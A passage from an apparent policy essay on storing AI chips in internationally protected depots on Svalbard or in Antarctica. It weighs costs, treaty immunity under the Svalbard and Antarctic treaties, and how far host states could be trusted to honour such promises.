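Running a cold store would cost far less than leaving the chips unused. The uranium bank's budget works out at $7.5 million a year, and Kazakhstan pays for the electricity, heating and local staff. If 100,000 H100s had a useful life of four years, their owners would lose about $775 million of the chips' value each year, roughly a hundred times the bank's annual budget. Norway would have no reason to compensate the owners, so the governments that required the deposits would have to. At a working site, the owners could keep earning money from permitted uses and pay for the power themselves.

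Voluntary donations paid for the uranium bank, but a chip store that relied on them could lose its guards if one donor stopped paying. Fixed contributions would be safer. They should be based on something like national income, because charging countries by the number of chips they declared would reward them for hiding some.

### Whether Norway could grant immunity on Svalbard

Norway could probably grant this immunity to an international agency without breaching the Svalbard Treaty. Articles 3 and 7 require equal treatment of the parties' nationals. If Norway protected American chips from seizure but not Indian ones, an Indian company would have good grounds to complain. An international agency is not a national of any country, and the immunity could cover whatever chips it held. The agency would also have to accept deposits from every treaty party's companies on the same terms. Norway has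 hosted an international body in this way on the mainland, under an agreement it signed in 2013 for the Arctic Council's secretariat in Tromsø.

The agreement could not describe the store as foreign territory, as Sikkut described the Estonian servers, because Norway cannot cede part of Svalbard on its own. A promise not to search the building would leave Norway's sovereignty intact. Article 3's ban on monopolies would be harder to avoid. Norway could let the agency hold deposited chips on the islands without giving it an exclusive right to do so, and separately forbid everyone else to keep large clusters there, but a critic might say that the two rules together created a monopoly.

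Article 9 is a reason to prefer Kazakhstan's terms to Luxembourg's, because it bars Norway from allowing warlike use of the islands. Under terms like Luxembourg's, Norwegian officials could enter the building only in emergencies, so Norway could not check for such use. Under terms like Kazakhstan's, Norwegian regulators could make limited inspections, and the agency would have a record of each one. At a working site, where the owners would worry about their secrets, Norway might have to accept reports from the agency's inspectors instead of inspecting the site itself.

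A direct agreement between Norway and the United States would cause more trouble, because Russia might ask for an equally protected data centre in Barentsburg. Article 3 gives rights to companies and people, so Norway could refuse the Russian government, but the refusal would look like discrimination. An agency open to all parties would give Norway a better answer to Russia. The Norwegian parliament would also have to write the immunity into law and extend it to Svalbard, so that a judge in Tromsø could dismiss a creditor's claim.

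### Who would sign in Antarctica

Kazakhstan's promise not to search the uranium store is valuable because everyone accepts that Kazakhstan could otherwise search it. In Antarctica, no state has a power to search that everyone accepts, but several might claim one. A chip store there would need the same promise from every government that might assert jurisdiction, not just from one host. Those governments are any claimant state, the state running the site, and the home states of the owners and staff.

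A claimant could make such a promise without giving up its claim. Australia, for example, could agree not to exercise any jurisdiction it might have over chips stored in its sector, and a clause modelled on Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty could confirm that nobody's position on sovereignty had changed. The state running the site would take on most of the practical duties that Kazakhstan has as host of the uranium bank, such as providing guards and power. New Zealand, Chile and other countries on the route would have to promise free passage for the chips, as Russia and China did for the uranium. A ship leaving Svalbard could reach the high seas without crossing a third country.

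The governments could seek these promises through the Antarctic Treaty's annual meeting or through a separate treaty. A binding measure from the annual meeting would commit all the claimants and Russia, but it would need consensus and then approval by each government. Even the measure that created the treaty's secretariat, adopted in 2003, did not take effect until 2009. The parties put that secretariat in Buenos Aires, where Argentina could sign an ordinary headquarters agreement.

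A separate treaty could begin with the countries that matter most for chips. It could include the United Arab Emirates, which has no vote in the Antarctic system, and give a special status to Taiwan, which already takes part in a Pacific tuna commission as a "fishing entity". The executive council that Scher and colleagues propose, initially just the United States and China, could change the terms without the agreement of the 29 governments that vote in the Antarctic system. But the treaty would not bind a country that stayed out. If Russia stayed out, it would have made no promise about the chips, though it would still have to respect the Antarctic Treaty, and it could send observers to the site under Article VII of that treaty.

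A separate treaty looks more practical, perhaps with a non-binding resolution of support from the annual meeting. The country that claims the site's sector would have to join the treaty, or the builders would have to use the unclaimed sector, which is harder to reach.

### Whether the clauses would hold

The main objection to all these clauses is that they bind only while the host, or the strongest party, wants them to. Professor Ian Walden similarly calls the enforceability of the Vienna Convention's rules "somewhat doubtful" in the Microsoft article.

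Embassies give some idea of how well such promises work. Most hosts stay out even when that is inconvenient, but a host that badly wants something inside can take it. In April 2024 Ecuadorian police broke into Mexico's embassy in Quito and arrested Jorge Glas, a former vice-president whom Mexico had granted asylum. Mexico cut off diplomatic relations and most governments in the region condemned the raid, but Ecuador kept Glas in prison. By contrast, when Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, took refuge in Ecuador's embassy in London in 2012, British police waited outside for almost seven years and went in only when Ecuador invited them.

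Defenders of the clauses can reply that the clauses would make a breach harder to carry out and easier to see. Without an immunity, a Norwegian official could hold the chips through an ordinary court order, and other governments might argue for months about whether Norway had done anything wrong. With an immunity, Norway would have to break a clear promise, overrule or ignore its own courts, and get past seals and sensors that would alert every depositor. That warning would be most useful at a cold store, because the chips there would take weeks to put to use.

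The agreement could also set in advance what Norway would pay for a breach. Norway's $2 trillion sovereign wealth fund has much of its money invested in other countries. Norway could let an arbitration tribunal collect up to $3.1 billion from those investments if Norway kept 100,000 deposited H100s. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the fund, so the penalty would not stop a government that thought its security was at stake, but it would compensate depositors.

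The reply is much less convincing for the United States and China. Other countries would find it hard to punish either of them, and neither is likely to give a tribunal access to its money. If either broke the clauses, it would lose at most the agreement itself, which a government preparing a breakout would already have decided to give up.
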